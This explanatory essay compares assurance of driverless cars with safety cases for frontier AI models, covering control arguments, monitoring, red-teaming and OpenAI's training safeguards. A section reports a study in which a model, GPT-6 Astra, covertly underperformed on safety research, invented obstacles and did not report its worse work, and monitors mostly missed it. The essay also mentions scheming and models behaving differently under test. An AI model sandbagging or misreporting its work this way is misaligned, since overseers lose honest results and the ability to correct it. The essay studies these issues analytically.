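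Much of the history behind these forecasts is also about modular pipelines and hand-written rules, so it is a poor guide to how fast a single trained network can improve. Karpathy's nines still matter for verification because, by the formula used for test miles, each extra nine takes ten times as many failure-free trials to confirm.

Koopman extends the lessons of driverless cars to what he calls embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. These machines are more like cars than general-purpose AI models are, because a robot can also hit someone.

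Few AI-safety researchers explicitly make the link to driving. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists autonomous vehicles, aviation and nuclear power among the industries that use safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that AMLAS, the York method for assuring learned components, may be useful for general-purpose AI. But AMLAS already loses much of its detail when the learned component does all of the driving. AI-safety researchers rarely discuss how the safety argument for a car changed when developers replaced its separate software parts with one network, although that is probably the closest precedent they have.

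### What the two kinds of network share

Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian or for giving a helpful but harmless answer, so developers use examples and rewards instead. A language model has no object list that an engineer could check, and nobody assigned jobs to its internal layers. Researchers find structure inside such models, but retraining can change it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki warned of the same problem in driving networks in 2017.

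Without a specification or stable parts, engineers mostly have to test the model as a whole. After retraining, the old test results are for a different network, so the developer has to make the argument again. This is a strong reason to expect driving and general-purpose AI to have the same difficulties.

Some driving companies use general-purpose models to develop their own, so a weakness in a general-purpose model could end up in a car. Nvidia built its Alpamayo driving models on a general vision-language model, and Waymo used Gemini to train one of its three modules.

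Developers of driving software, however, gave up parts they already had, while large language models never had comparable parts. Engineers can compare Tesla's cars with Waymo's to see what modular structure contributes, although the companies differ in many other ways. They can't do the same for language models, because no modular one of similar ability exists. Driving is therefore more useful as a test of what can replace evidence about parts than as a preview of losing that evidence.

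### How safety cases came to frontier AI

"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed a way to argue that such a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They based it partly on failure modes and effects analysis, one of the two methods that Nvidia's engineers tried on an end-to-end driving design. It has six steps:

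1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, the monitoring software and the staff, and the setting it will operate in.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) leaving the server.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the whole into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs.
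5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes by itself.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

The fourth step resembles dividing a modular pipeline into parts, but in their example the division stops at the edge of the model. Engineers can analyse the agent separately from its monitor, but they still treat the agent itself as one piece. Nvidia's engineers ran into the same limit when the whole driving network became a single node in their fault tree.

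Clymer and colleagues then sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds. The last column adds the nearest counterpart in driving.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Nearest counterpart in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | A delivery robot too light and slow to kill anyone |
| Control | It could not do so with the safeguards in place | A runtime checker |
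| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended | Judging a single network by how it drives |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | In part, Waymo's AI-based validation layer |

They expect developers to start with inability arguments and move down the list as AI becomes more powerful. These arguments follow a fairly clear procedure. A red team, whose members play the attackers, lists ways to cause a disaster and designs tasks that anyone following those plans would have to complete. Developers then train the model to do those tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it could not carry out the plans.

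Carmakers could never use that argument, because any car heavy enough to carry people can kill someone. They had to start with arguments about control and trustworthiness, which Buhl and colleagues say frontier developers cannot yet support with well-established methods. Driving is therefore most informative about the arguments that developers of general-purpose models will need next.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. As an example of an objective, they give a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Confirming this directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Developers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as whether the model fails tests of dangerous capabilities. Waymo also uses a substitute when it counts serious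 injuries together with deaths, but both result from crashes, a much closer link than the one between failing a laboratory task and being unable to cause a disaster.

### Premises that need a limited domain

A Level 4 car stays within its operational design domain, where its developer can measure how often it meets rain, cyclists or sudden cut-ins. Users can, however, ask a general-purpose model almost anything. Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls the evaluation of such models "intractable" for much the same reason.

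One premise that holds less well for general-purpose models is that testing resembles use. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together put far more effort than the evaluators did into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. This is a worse problem than the long tail of rare situations in driving, because a car's failure to recognise a motorcyclist lying in the road doesn't make that situation more common. A prompt that nobody would have typed by chance can become common within hours once someone posts it online, so a developer can learn very little from its past frequency.

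Another premise is that the red team is about as good as its real opponents. Clymer and colleagues consider this hard to justify because no team will find the best scaffolding for every task. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory or a plan to follow. A carmaker usually decides what equipment and software its cars have, but customers of a general-purpose model keep building new tools around it. Buhl and colleagues add a safety margin for this. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, and the developer must prepare a new safety case once the model exceeds that margin.

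*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* proposes giving general AI systems an operational design domain of their own. This is sensible for a model that only answers questions about a bank's accounts, and Buhl and colleagues also suggest that developers may have to make separate safety cases for specific applications. But the boundary is harder to enforce for a general-purpose model than for a robotaxi, which can compare its position with a map and refuse to leave the city. A toxicologist and a murderer may ask about a poison in the same words, so a filter that decides whether the question is in scope needs judgement that nobody can fully specify.

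The software also has to enforce limits on a system's use. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport automation for more than 50 years, criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot away from the limited-access freeways it was designed for. A developer that bans medical use in its terms of service but lets the model answer medical questions has likewise set a limit that its software doesn't enforce.

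### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that frontier developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. They work at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed. They say published arguments mostly treat a model as safe because its developers could not find a problem before release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes do not crash.

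They also found gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published example, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why those tests are enough. Frontier AI developers also have no equivalent of ISO 26262 from which to derive requirements. The closest thing to its integrity levels is the danger levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind define for their models, but these rest on the companies' voluntary commitments.

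Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early and reduce each one throughout the model's life. For example, a model's huge training text will contain some information useful for making weapons, and developers cannot remove it all. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because refusal training is imperfect, and document the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk.

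Buhl and colleagues had already described the safety case as a document that developers should maintain from design onwards, so the criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on deployment. Driving also shows the limits of the York remedy. The Warwick safety case for Wayve covers the developer's whole process in detail, but it leaves open whether a good process produces a good network. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker engine part will be, but a developer who changes the training data usually has to train the model and test it to learn the effect.

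Feakins and colleagues report a different objection from the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. The worry is reasonable, since people whose job is to argue that a product is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", meaning that the safety case only confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

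### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

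The guidelines cover how OpenAI trains a model, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes the main checks:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
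- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a discovery such as a new security hole might invalidate the argument, a plan to pause all the affected training takes effect.

The dissenting report serves the same purpose as the "defeaters" in the Warwick scheme, and the plan to pause gives the argument practical consequences. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument, though that access would not let them refuse approval, as RDW could with Tesla.

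A general-purpose model can be a hazard before anyone decides to deploy it, so its developers need part of the safety case earlier than carmakers do. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Driving has no real counterpart to a safety case for training, because a half-trained driving network on a server cannot hit anyone.

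### When behaviour depends on the purpose of the task

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without reporting that its work was worse. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

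OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks included work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but researchers did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Transformer reported in September that the company had warned, in the document it published with the model, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

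A driving network can also behave differently in tests, as Alpamayo may have done in Uber's simulator. Engineers can reduce this difference by making the simulator more realistic. But Astra's results changed with the stated purpose of the work, and making a safety task more realistic does not change its purpose.

This undermines the statistics more than a shortage of tests does. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks that resemble a test and in one of every 100 that don't. It will probably pass 3,000 tests without a failure, and its failure rate would then be estimated at below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In ordinary use the real rate would be ten times that limit. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the tests are representative of ordinary use, and these tests aren't.

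The same doubt applies to measured improvements. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, in which a training method cut scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate) from over 10% to under 1%. The result is encouraging, but it holds outside the tests only if the model behaves the same way there. OpenAI's new guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

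### Physical limits and countable harms

Shladover thinks driving and language models differ fundamentally, mainly because driving puts lives at risk. American drivers have a fatal crash about once in 3.6 million hours and an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours. At those rates, someone driving day and night would have an injury crash every seven years and a fatal one every 411. He argues that complex software rarely runs that long without failing, so driving software must meet much higher standards than a language model in a desktop or phone app. He also wants explicit algorithmic guardrails around the learned parts and safety cases that regulators review before deployment.

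His comparison was fair for a chatbot that only drafts emails. It is less convincing now that developers let models work for long periods and act on other computers. How much harm a model can do depends on what people connect it to, and Cummings's warnings about weapons and reactors concern the same kind of model.

Shladover's figures point to a remaining difference. Crashes can be counted and divided by hours of driving, but there is no agreed count of the harms from general-purpose models, or even an agreed list of which harms to count. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. A chatbot's bad advice may also contribute to an injury weeks later, without anyone connecting the two.

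A car's checker can also use physics. It can calculate the safe distance in RSS from the two cars' speeds, a response time and assumed rates of acceleration and braking, and engineers can prove that the rule works if those assumptions hold. No similar formula can tell whether a general-purpose model's answer is safe. Developers can enforce some hard limits around the model with ordinary code, such as blocking its internet access, capping what it can spend or requiring a person's approval before it deletes files. These restrict what the model can do, but they don't show whether a program it has written contains a hidden flaw.

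In other respects a general-purpose model is easier to check than a car. A runtime checker in a car has perhaps a tenth of a second, while a developer can hold back a written answer for several seconds as a second model reads it. A general-purpose model is also easier to stop. OpenAI can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a car at 60 km/h would travel almost 600 metres in that time. Pausing a model usually does no harm, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a company's database may also do damage.

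Testers can also repeat a single question exactly, which they cannot do with a moment on the road. This advantage shrinks in long tasks, because each action changes the model's next input, just as steering changes what a car's cameras record.

### The cost of waiting

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw almost the opposite lesson from driving. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), they focus on two federal bills that failed after 2017. The bills would have set national rules for autonomous vehicles and overridden some state laws. More than 278,000 people died in US traffic crashes from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer do not blame the bills' opponents for all of those deaths, but they argue that excessive caution creates an "invisible graveyard" of people whom new technology would have saved.

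They see the same mistake in the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the United States. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

Delay does harm, and Waymo's injury record suggests that the harm could be large, but its size depends on how many driverless cars would have been on the road and how safe they would have been. If such cars had done 1% of American driving in those seven years and cut deaths by 80%, roughly Waymo's reduction in injuries, they would have saved about 2,200 people. They would have had to drive more than 30 billion miles a year, over a hundred times Waymo's total by June 2026. If they had instead been twice as deadly as human drivers, about 2,800 more people would have died. In 2017 nobody had the evidence to tell which was more likely, and Cruise's early driverless cars later crashed more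 often than the human benchmark.

Writers at the R Street Institute want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to guide policy. This works reasonably well for cars, because each crash harms a few people and regulators can order a recall before many more follow. It works less well for the catastrophes that frontier safety cases address, because the first real-world result might be thousands of deaths.

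Feakins and colleagues recommend applying a rule from British safety law to such trade-offs in frontier AI. A company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule takes the losses caused by delay into account, but it still needs a rough estimate of the risk. The estimate for driverless cars came from miles driven on the road, but an estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened has to come from the arguments in the safety case.

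### Which lessons transfer

The most useful method to carry over is to change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes. Uber's researchers did this when they replaced the sentences in Alpamayo's reasoning, and OpenAI did it when it gave Astra matched tasks with different stated purposes. The method needs no specification or readable parts, and it can expose a difference that would not show in an average score, but someone still has to think of what to change.

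Regression testing also carries over from driving to general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's staff revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Waymo follows a similar pattern when it takes its cars off freeways, works on a fault and then returns them. Its repeated trouble with school buses and closed lanes is also a warning for AI developers, because a model that passes a test based on an old failure may still fail in a slightly different situation.

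Cummings's research on attention is a reason to be careful about relying on human supervisors. During four hours of simulated driving, people's brain activity fell on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves. RDW approved Tesla's system on the basis that an attentive driver would catch its mistakes. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day has a role similar to that driver's. A camera can check whether a driver is looking at the road, but not whether a reviewer has understood 500 lines of code.

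Driving also shows why outsiders need to see the evidence. Basic disputes remain unresolved because Tesla's crash reports are redacted and RDW's file is sealed. OpenAI promises in its guidelines to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but the promise is voluntary and the company can withdraw it.

The statistical case for driverless cars carries over least to general-purpose models. It needs a count of harms, a measure of exposure and a human benchmark, and no single benchmark fits a model that does thousands of different jobs. Developers and their customers can get all three by checking one use at a time. For example, a hospital that uses a model only to draft discharge letters can count errors per thousand letters, compare them with doctors' errors and repeat the count for each new version. Those figures would not cover the risk that someone uses the model to develop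 weapons or that it escapes its developer's control, because these risks do not depend on how the hospital uses it.
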